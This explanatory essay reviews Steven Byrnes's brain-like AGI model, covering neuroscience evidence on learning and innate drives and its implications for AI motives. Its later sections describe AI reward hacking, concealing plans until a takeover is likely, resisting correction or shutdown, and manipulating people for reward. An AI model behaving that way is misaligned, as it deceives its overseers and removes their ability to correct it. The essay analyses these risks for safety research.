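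Bennett considers convergent evolution more likely, since most of the major groups related to insects have no mushroom bodies. He overstates this by including annelids, many of which have them. However, several annelid branches lack them, including one of the earliest to split off, which suggests that mushroom bodies evolved within the annelids.

Byrnes's model doesn't depend much on the homology, because it describes how mammalian brains work now. If insects and vertebrates separately evolved a learning centre alongside innate circuits, that would even suggest the arrangement is a good one. Byrnes would only have to give up the idea that our lineage had a Learning Subsystem before it had a backbone.

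### The telencephalon's share of the brain

Byrnes also compares how much of the brain the telencephalon takes up in different animals. The last column below gives the telencephalon's volume divided by the volume of the rest of the brain.

| Animal | Telencephalon's share of brain volume | Ratio to the rest of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 87% | 6.7 |
| Chimpanzees | 79% | 3.8 |
| Certain parrots | 77% | 3.3 |
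| Chickens | 51% | 1.0 |
| Crocodiles | 45% | 0.8 |
| Frogs | 22% | 0.3 |

He concludes that recognisably intelligent, flexible behaviour needs a greatly enlarged Learning Subsystem. The table runs from frogs at the bottom to humans at the top, like the old ladder of species, but parrots are almost level with chimpanzees, their very distant relatives, and far above chickens. A large telencephalon therefore evolved more than once. Parrots and chickens make the most useful comparison because they share so much ancestry.

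Still, this comparison covers only a few animals and doesn't measure their intelligence. The telencephalon also tends to make up a larger share of larger brains, regardless of the animal's abilities. That share doesn't reflect absolute size, and a chimpanzee's brain is many times bigger than a parrot's. The telencephalon doesn't exactly match the Learning Subsystem either, since it includes the pallidum and leaves out the cerebellum.

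The figures also cannot show that the extra tissue learns from scratch, because the cortex would have grown too if evolution had added specialised innate circuits to it.

### The amygdala and the boundary

In *The proto-cortical amygdala*, James, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) give some support to Byrnes's grouping of the amygdala with the cortex. They argue that the deep part of the amygdala, the basolateral complex, works as an early form of neocortex. They review evidence that it develops from the pallium, as the neocortex does. Its neurons resemble those in the deeper layers of the neocortex in structure, chemistry and gene activity, although they form clusters instead of layers.

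A shared origin does not prove that the amygdala learns from scratch. The review's description of the amygdala is also closer to MacLean's than to Byrnes's. In the review, the amygdala produces a quick instinctive reaction, which the neocortex then controls and adapts. In Byrnes's model, the amygdala makes a learned prediction, and the innate reaction comes from the hypothalamus and brainstem. Both descriptions fit an animal that learns to freeze at a tone because a shock usually follows it.

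Smell is a harder case for Byrnes. Cory Root, Richard Axel and colleagues reported in 2014 that mice need the cortical amygdala, a part nearer the surface, for their innate attraction to some odours and avoidance of others. When the team used light to activate the neurons that had responded to such an odour, the mice behaved as if they could smell it. This could be one of the few small exceptions Byrnes expects to his division, but if such cases turned out to be common, his boundary would be in the wrong place.

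The basolateral amygdala and the prefrontal cortex have such dense two-way connections that some researchers suggest studying them as a single circuit. This fits Byrnes's model, which puts both in the Learning Subsystem. Other pathways cross the boundary between his two subsystems. James and colleagues describe routes for defensive behaviour that run from the prefrontal cortex through the cingulate cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and hypothalamus to the midbrain. Byrnes's model needs pathways of this kind to carry the Thought Assessors' predictions, so finding many of them is not evidence against it. Better evidence against it would be learned concepts in the hypothalamus or built-in reactions in the cortex.

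Curiosity shows that the boundary between the two subsystems is partly a matter of convention. A reader of the series asked Byrnes whether a curiosity drive might come from the organisation of the telencephalon, perhaps as a motivation to reduce prediction errors. Byrnes replied that learning from errors is different from wanting to avoid them. The cortex learns from its errors, but people seek out novelty and do not choose to spend all day in a dark room, where they could predict almost everything. He agreed that the brainstem must use signals about the telencephalon's activity to calculate reward. If one of those connections produces curiosity, he said, it is a little arbitrary whether to attribute it to the telencephalon or the brainstem. So the brainstem may issue the reward for curiosity, but it needs the cortex to work out what is surprising.

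### Evolved modules and pretraining

Many evolutionary psychologists reject learning from scratch altogether. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped found the field, argued that a general-purpose learner would have no single standard of success, because choosing good food and choosing a good mate are different problems. It would also have too little experience to choose among the many possible conclusions. They expected natural selection to produce specialised mechanisms, or modules, with relevant knowledge built in. Steven Pinker brought similar arguments to a wide audience in *The Blank Slate*.

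Byrnes has a good answer to the point about success, since the Steering Subsystem can supply a different standard for each problem. The shortage of experience is a more serious objection, but innate help with learning need not be innate knowledge. Byrnes gives the example of convolutional networks, which engineers use to recognise images. Their design assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. These networks still start with random connection strengths, but they need far fewer images to learn than a network without those assumptions.

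People who speak of "evolutionary pretraining" instead compare the newborn cortex to a neural network that has already been trained on one task and can quickly adapt to another. A commenter on Byrnes's second post argued that edges have surrounded animals for as long as there have been eyes, so evolution probably wouldn't leave every visual cortex to discover them again. Neurons in the visual cortex respond selectively to edges at particular angles even in animals whose eyelids have been kept shut from birth.

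Byrnes asked whether this would be true without the retina's spontaneous waves of activity. The commenter answered that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex about as badly as being born without eyes. Mutant mice whose waves are less well coordinated fail to track moving stripes. These results suggest that the visual cortex learns about edges from the waves, though the waves might only help connections grow in the right places.

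If the cortex does learn from the waves, the dispute is partly about words, because the waves would then be a kind of pretraining, set up by the genome, within the animal's own lifetime. The commenter also doubted that anyone could say when a brain has been "initialised", since it goes on forming connections while it learns. Byrnes suggested another test. If programmers someday wrote code that did what the cortex does, for the same reasons, might that code start from random values? The commenter accepted that it might but still doubted that a real cortex does, so the concession supports Byrnes's case about AI more than his case about biology.

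Byrnes's evidence is strongest for the cerebellum. Its granule cells, which number about 50 billion and make up more than half the neurons in the brain, mix incoming signals in many different combinations. He argues that the mixture in each cell is random, partly because a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify so many connections. Genetically identical flies also differ in the wiring of the corresponding cells in the mushroom body. If the mixing is random, the next set of neurons can use the signals only by learning what they mean.

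Byrnes extends the argument to the cortex, where it is less convincing. As a commenter pointed out, neighbouring cells in the cortex's input layer often respond to similar things. Random wiring among neighbours would therefore scramble very little, and evolution could still prepare the next layer.

Newborn babies provide another test, because their useful unlearned behaviour should come from the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes cites Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and only gradually begins to do so. Older infants are less informative because, by three months, a baby has had about 4 million waking seconds to learn.

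### Faces and brain organoids

Face recognition is a good test because adult monkeys and people have patches of cortex that respond more to faces than to other things. In *Seeing Faces Is Necessary for Face-Domain Formation* (2017), Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues described three macaques they had raised without any sight of faces. Their caretakers wore welding masks. Brain scans later showed a normal map of the visual field and patches for other categories, including hands, but no normal face patches.

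That finding is evidence against a ready-made face module in the cortex, but it is not conclusive, since the monkeys might have begun with face patches and lost them through disuse. The study also poses a problem for Byrnes, who thinks the human brainstem directs a newborn's attention to faces, because the deprived monkeys did not prefer to look at faces. However, Yoichi Sugita reported in 2008 that monkeys raised without seeing faces did prefer them, so it remains unclear whether monkeys have an innate preference for faces.

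In 2020, N. Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues scanned 15 people who had been blind from birth while they touched 3D-printed faces, hands, chairs and mazes. The lateral fusiform gyrus, where sighted people also have a face patch, responded most strongly to the faces. A face patch can therefore form in the usual place in someone who has never seen a face. But blind people know faces by touch, including their own, so the experiment does not show that knowledge of faces is innate. The researchers suggest that long-range connections determine where the patch forms, and Byrnes already counts such connections as innate architecture.

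Brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, allow a test without sensory experience. In *Preconfigured Neuronal Firing Sequences in Human Brain Organoids* (2025), Tjitse van der Molen and colleagues found that neurons in organoids spontaneously fire in structured sequences. Slices of cortex from newborn mice produced similar sequences, but cortical neurons that the team had separated and regrown in a dish did not. This structure seems to come from how the tissue assembles itself.

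The organoid results rule out a cortex with no initial structure, but Byrnes never proposed one. The sequences would count against his claim only if they helped an animal before it had learned anything, which experiments on tissue in a dish cannot test. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that the brain begins with meaningless patterns and that experience gives some of them meaning. Byrnes finds this compatible with learning from scratch, because the patterns are of no use to the animal until they have meaning.

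### Where the cell types are

In 2023 several teams published atlases that classified cells across the whole mouse brain by their gene activity. One, by Zizhen Yao and colleagues, sorted about 4 million cells into 5,322 clusters. The greatest variety was in deep regions such as the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. The cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum mostly repeat the same types of cell with modest local variations. Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to have the most kinds of neuron, and Richard Masland had once estimated that it might contain as many as 1,000.

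Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, explain the pattern with Byrnes's two subsystems. A learning algorithm can store more if it has more copies of the same parts, much as an artificial neural network improves with more adjustable parameters. An innate reaction needs its own circuit. To swallow safely, for example, an animal must contract dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinate them with its breathing. Chen and Macosko describe the difference as a power law:

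T = cN^b

Here N is the number of neurons in a region, T is the number of neuron types, c is a constant, and b determines how quickly T increases with N. They propose that b is below 1 in the Learning Subsystem and above 1 in the Steering Subsystem. For example, a region with ten times as many neurons would have only about 1.6 times as many types if b were 0.2, but about 16 times as many if b were 1.2.

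The atlas data are independent of Byrnes, but this explanation of them is not, since Chen and Macosko thank him for inspiring the subsystem concept and for help during the writing. Still, his theory fits the data well and gives a reason why the hypothalamus should need so many more kinds of neuron than the much larger cortex.

Embryonic development could explain why cells vary more in the hypothalamus and brainstem than in the neocortex, whether or not the cortex learns from scratch. The hypothalamus and brainstem grow from many small zones with different combinations of active genes, whereas the neocortex grows from a broad sheet of similar cells. The thalamus also doesn't fit neatly into a two-part division, because it has a great variety of cells even though one of its main jobs is to work with the cortex.

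The pattern also fits evolutionary pretraining. A trained neural network has the same components as an untrained one and differs only in the strengths of its connections, which an atlas of cell types does not record. Even evolved modules could use the same types of neuron with different wiring. Byrnes argues that a uniform cortex could handle vision, language and planning only by learning them, and it is hard to see how the genome could specify all the necessary connections. But the genome might specify enough of them to give the cortex a useful start, and the atlases cannot rule that out.

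## What the model implies about the motives of AGI

Jeff Hawkins divides the brain in almost the same place as Byrnes, yet he thinks an AGI built on the brain's methods would be safe. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that engineers need to copy only the neocortex and can leave out the "old brain", his name for the rest of the brain. He compares the neocortex to a map, which people can use for good or harm but which has no motives of its own.

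Hawkins also doubts the familiar story of a machine that causes a disaster by following one instruction. The machine would have to accept its first instruction and ignore all later ones, and it would need enough control over communications, transport and industry to keep people from stopping it. He expects engineers to add safeguards, much as some cars brake for an obstacle whatever the driver does.

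Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that a cortex alone would have no dangerous drives, but nobody plans to build only a cortex. Hawkins imagines robots that build a settlement on Mars and remarks that they mustn't lie around in the sunlight all day, so something has to make them prefer building. He describes how this works in an animal looking for food. The old brain produces hunger, the neocortex finds two routes to food, and the old brain rejects the one that crosses a field where tigers live. In a robot, programmers would have to write the part that rejects plans, and Byrnes finds nothing in Hawkins's book about what they should write.

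He has a similar objection to the safeguards. Programmers could add a module that stops a robot from copying its own code. But a robot with some reason to copy itself would look for a way around the module, and would be far more intelligent than the module.

Byrnes has the stronger argument, because Hawkins defends only the safety of the learning subsystem, and the danger depends on the whole system. AGI could still be safe, as Hawkins expects, if the steering subsystem turns out to be easy to write well.

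### Do all motives come from steering?

Hawkins wants the neocortex to thwart the old brain, so that people pursue knowledge instead of obeying their urges. Byrnes thinks this contradicts the comparison of the neocortex to a map, since a neocortex without goals would have no reason to thwart anything. He thinks all motives, including the desire for knowledge or justice, ultimately come from the Steering Subsystem. There must be a reason why a hunger striker cares about freedom rather than ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills. We can then ask why the striker cares about that reason, and keep asking until the answer is that something simply feels good or bad.

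Byrnes also uses the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess and Go by planning with a model it had built from experience. He argues that if its reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never begin to fight for justice. This is a good argument about planners that learn from reward, but it doesn't cover every possible design. A language model that has only learned to predict text can write out a plan without ever having received a reward.

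Byrnes's philosophical argument comes from David Hume, who held that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Predicting sensory inputs teaches the cortex only what is the case, so Byrnes concludes that its values must come from elsewhere. But Hume's point is about logic, and a brain circuit can turn a prediction into an action without deducing anything. Even if the argument works, it shows only that something else must supply the values, not that the hypothalamus does.

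In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days. The longer the separation, the more time the mice spent together afterwards. In the preoptic part of the hypothalamus, one group of neurons was active during isolation and another during reunion. When the researchers used light to activate the isolation neurons in mice that had company, the mice sought more contact. They also avoided the chamber where the light came on, which suggests that the activity felt unpleasant. Silencing the same neurons made isolated mice less interested in company.

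The mice detected company largely by touch. Those that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider were as eager for contact afterwards as mice that had been completely alone. But isolated mice became less eager when they ran through a cloth-lined tunnel 30 times, while an unlined tunnel had no effect. The soft cloth inhibited more than 90% of the isolation neurons the team recorded.

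This is close to what Byrnes would predict. The circuit needs only a sensory cue that usually means a sister is nearby, not a concept of a sister. A piece of cloth partly satisfies the drive, which also shows how far an innate social drive can be from kindness.

Other preoptic neurons affect mating and parenting. Activating one group makes male mice mount females and even inanimate objects, according to the review *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*. Davis (2023) found in *A neural circuit for male sexual behavior and reward* that activating these neurons also releases dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in reward. *Stress drives a switch in sex preference* reports that activating another group makes males less aggressive and more inclined to groom pups.

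The hypothalamus can produce social motives as well as hunger and thirst, at least in mice, but this doesn't show that all motives begin there. The mating neurons receive information about the other animal's sex from the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, outside the hypothalamus, and the isolation neurons receive input from the cortex, hippocampus and amygdala. Byrnes expects such connections because his Thought Assessors need them. But nobody has traced a person's sense of justice to a group of hypothalamic cells, and Byrnes's claim that motives of that kind begin in the hypothalamus still rests mostly on the argument that a chain of reasons must end somewhere.

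### Why the default is indifference

If an AGI needs a Steering Subsystem, its programmers have to decide which drives to include. Byrnes sorts the possibilities into three categories.

| Category | Examples | Needed for intelligence? | Can programmers write them now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: drives that intelligence requires | Curiosity, perhaps attention to human speech | Yes | Probably |
| B: other human drives | Compassion, guilt, a sense of fairness, disgust | No | Not the social ones |
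| C: drives that programmers invent | Raising a bank balance, designing a better solar cell | No | Often easily, but nobody knows how to make them safe |

His argument about the default then runs as follows:

1. A brain-like AGI needs a reward function, because without one it would pursue nothing.
2. The reward function must include curiosity and anything else that intelligence requires.
3. Programmers will add drives of their own invention, because these are easy to write and get useful work out of the AGI.
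4. Human social instincts aren't necessary for intelligence, and nobody knows how to write them.
5. If researchers carry on as they do now, they will therefore leave social instincts out.
6. An AGI without social instincts, or some substitute for them, has no innate basis for caring about people.

The model implies that AGI will, by default, understand people without caring about them. It might still treat them well as a means to an end, such as winning allies.

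Byrnes thinks an AGI needs curiosity early in training, before it knows enough to see that information is useful. On its own, though, curiosity might lead the AGI to study the shapes of clouds forever, so he suggests adding a drive to attend to people and their language. Neither drive would make the AGI care about people, and curiosity can be dangerous in itself. In *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post of his series, Byrnes imagines an AGI so interested in the digits of π that it covers the Earth with computers to calculate them.

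The fifth step is a forecast about programmers, and neuroscience can't settle it. A company might well want its AGI to be kind, if only because customers would prefer that, but it may not know how to write the code. Much depends on whether anyone works out how to do that in time.

### The evidence from sociopaths

Byrnes argues that intelligence doesn't require social instincts, using the example of high-functioning sociopaths, a couple of whom he has known well. They understand language, science and other people, and they can carry out elaborate plans. They can answer questions about honour and justice correctly, but the answers don't motivate them. He cites Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test*, in which someone who had tried to teach psychopaths empathy through a course concluded that it had only made them better at faking empathy.

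By Byrnes's own account, however, sociopaths have some social instincts, since they would rather manipulate people than toys. They also grew up among people and learned from them, perhaps partly because they found people interesting. So they can't show that someone with no social drives would become intelligent. Byrnes also mentions autistic people, people with schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM who has no amygdala and hardly any negative social emotions. They all have general intelligence and, he argues, very different social drives, but none of them lacks social drives entirely.

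His conclusion only requires that people can be highly intelligent with little or no compassion. That would show that compassion isn't a requirement for intelligence, even if some interest in other people is. He suggests that the strength of each drive varies between individuals and can be close to zero. In a modest parallel from the loneliness experiments, two strains of mice had similar numbers of isolation neurons after three days alone, but the neurons were more active in the strain that sought more company.

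### An AGI rewarded for a bank balance

Suppose programmers reward an AGI for any increase in a company's bank balance:

r = B₁ − B₀

B₀ is the balance at the start of the day, B₁ is the balance at the end, and r is the reward. At first the AGI can do little besides ordinary business, so it learns to sell things at a profit, and everyone is pleased. Then it discovers loans. Borrowing $1 million gives it a reward of 1 million, although the company is no richer, so the programmers change the rule to subtract debts. Next, the AGI tries to alter the records on the bank's website, and the programmers fix that as well.

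Researchers already correct rewards by trial and error. One program, trained on a boat-racing game, drove in circles while on fire because that scored more points than finishing the course. Another learned to avoid losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever. When this happens, researchers usually switch the program off, change its reward or its training, and try again. Byrnes thinks this explains how reinforcement learning has succeeded despite so many badly specified rewards.

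The remedy stops working once the AGI can plan around the programmers. Suppose it finds a way to steal $1 billion and expects them to change its reward if they notice. If it stays honest, it expects to add $1 million before they next revise its reward. If it conceals the plan and has a 10% chance of success, its expected gain is $100 million. It judges both options by what it wants now, so it has no reason to welcome a correction that would make it want something else. It might do better by behaving perfectly until its chance of success reaches 90%, and the programmers would see nothing to correct while it waited.

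An AGI that wants to cure cancer has a reason to avoid being switched off or given another goal, since either would stop it from finding a cure. Many other goals would also give an AGI reasons to protect itself, gain resources and keep its goals unchanged, which AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence.

Byrnes expects loss of control to come suddenly, because people tend not to launch coups until they are fairly confident of winning. But many coups fail, and an AGI that overestimated its chances could give people a useful warning, though they would still need a better reward function.

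The argument also assumes that the AGI cares about what happens weeks or months ahead. Byrnes accepts that it could have other preferences, as people do. He rejects the idea of an AGI with no preferences about the future, because it would achieve little and a competitor would soon build one that achieved more.

### Would the AGI want what the programmers reward?

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward shapes an agent's goals but doesn't necessarily become its goal, though examples like this one often assume it does. During training, reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it. The agent may end up wanting to run a successful shop, for instance, and have no interest in the number in the account. Similarly, most people know that certain drugs would strongly stimulate their reward circuits but don't want to take them.

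Byrnes's model separates reward from desire, since the AGI acts on a learned prediction of how good a plan is. Many predictions can fit the same history of rewards. If programmers punish an AGI whenever they catch it lying, it could learn to dislike lying or to dislike getting caught. So Byrnes can accept that an AGI may not want what its programmers reward, but he counts this as another way for training to go wrong, since a goal that arises by accident could be just as indifferent to people.

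He also expects the gap between reward and desire to shrink in some cases. A brain-like AGI keeps learning, and its predictions tend to become more accurate. A perfectly accurate predictor would rate taking control of the reward signal very highly. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes imagines giving an AGI a bank account with $100,000 in it and promising to press its reward button once he can withdraw $1 billion from that account. He thinks the AGI would do useful work until it could trick or force people into pressing the button.

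Turner's objection weakens any confident prediction about which goal the AGI will have, but it gives no reason to expect a kind one. It does suggest trying to instill good goals early, because the AGI might then protect them from later changes, just as it would protect bad ones. Byrnes doubts that good goals would come first, because seeming honest is probably easier to learn than being honest.

### Two routes to safety

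Byrnes sees two ways to avoid the default. In what he calls controlled AGI, designers choose what the AGI should want, such as to do what its supervisor asks, and use rewards and tools for inspecting its thoughts to instill that motive. In social-instinct AGI, researchers would work out how human social drives operate and build them into the AGI, leaving out the worst, such as spite. They would know the process that produced the AGI's motives, but not exactly what it would want.

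Byrnes is more hopeful about social instincts than about controlled AGI, but he recommends work on both. People show that social instincts can sometimes produce decent behaviour, whereas controlled AGI has no example in nature. Copying the instincts wouldn't guarantee human-like results, since an AGI wouldn't grow up with a human body and might think far faster than any person. A loving upbringing wouldn't be enough on its own either. Some wolves and chimpanzees raised affectionately in people's homes have badly injured people.

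Both routes depend on knowing which reward functions lead to which motives. In 2025, Byrnes called for a research field of "reward function design", and his *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* makes it a priority. He thinks most existing work considers too narrow a range of rewards. In nearly all of it, the reward depends only on what an agent visibly does, so an agent that hides its misbehaviour gets the same reward as one that behaves well. Byrnes believes such rewards will always produce dangerous AGI. Human social drives seem to work differently, because they also respond to what a person is thinking.

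In notes from July 2026, Byrnes considers two of these drives as a starting point. Sympathy Reward makes other people's happiness pleasant and their suffering unpleasant. An AGI with only this drive might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Approval Reward makes it pleasant when somebody thinks well of you, and in people it develops into pride and respect for social norms. He hopes this second drive would keep Sympathy Reward in check.

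The notes list several problems with this plan. The AGI might care as little about people as people do about bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. It might also seek approval by brainwashing everyone. However, Byrnes observes that people also try to live up to imaginary judges, such as cartoon characters, whose approval they can't win by brainwashing. He is unsure whether that kind of pride would last in an AGI with no fear of getting caught.

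Byrnes's favourite option is an AGI with the temperament of a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", which would study the dangers of more powerful AI and tell people what it found. He suggests building it with a strong innate dislike of confusion, which he thinks can grow into pride in being honest. He admits that this temperament resembles his own. He expects the plan to fail, but he considers the alternatives worse.

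A reader of the notes proposed making AGIs risk-averse instead, so that they would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over. Byrnes replied that payment works only while people control what the AGI can get. An offer of $500 would mean little to an AGI running 100 copies of itself, each with its own income.

### Does the argument reach language models?

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes writes that, as far as safety is concerned, brain-like AGI has more in common with MuZero than with today's language models. In his view, language models get most of their abilities by imitating human writing. They can therefore pick up considerate behaviour without anyone having written a drive for it, so the fourth and fifth steps of his argument don't carry over to them directly. But he thinks that relying on imitation also prevents them from working things out far beyond what people already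 know, as human societies have done over the centuries.

Byrnes argues in *The technical alignment problem* that understanding a goal isn't the same as adopting it. He is replying to some people's expectation that AGI will behave at least as well as chatbots do because it will be even better at understanding what people mean. He borrows an example from the writer Scott Alexander. If aliens proved that they had created humanity and had meant people to eat their own children, people would understand the intention and still refuse to carry it out.

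Byrnes allows that language models may have the problem too. A coding model that has to remove a certain kind of fault from a program won't normally do it by deleting the whole program, but he says it sometimes might.

Byrnes regards language models and brain-like AGI as different in kind, but developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, so the contrast is partly a matter of degree. The more of its ability a model gets from reward, the more his warnings about reward apply to it. His claim that the safety benefits of imitation come with a severe limit on ability is also open to question. The limit would be less severe if imitation could take a model well beyond what people know. If the model got there through reinforcement learning instead, it might lose some of those benefits.
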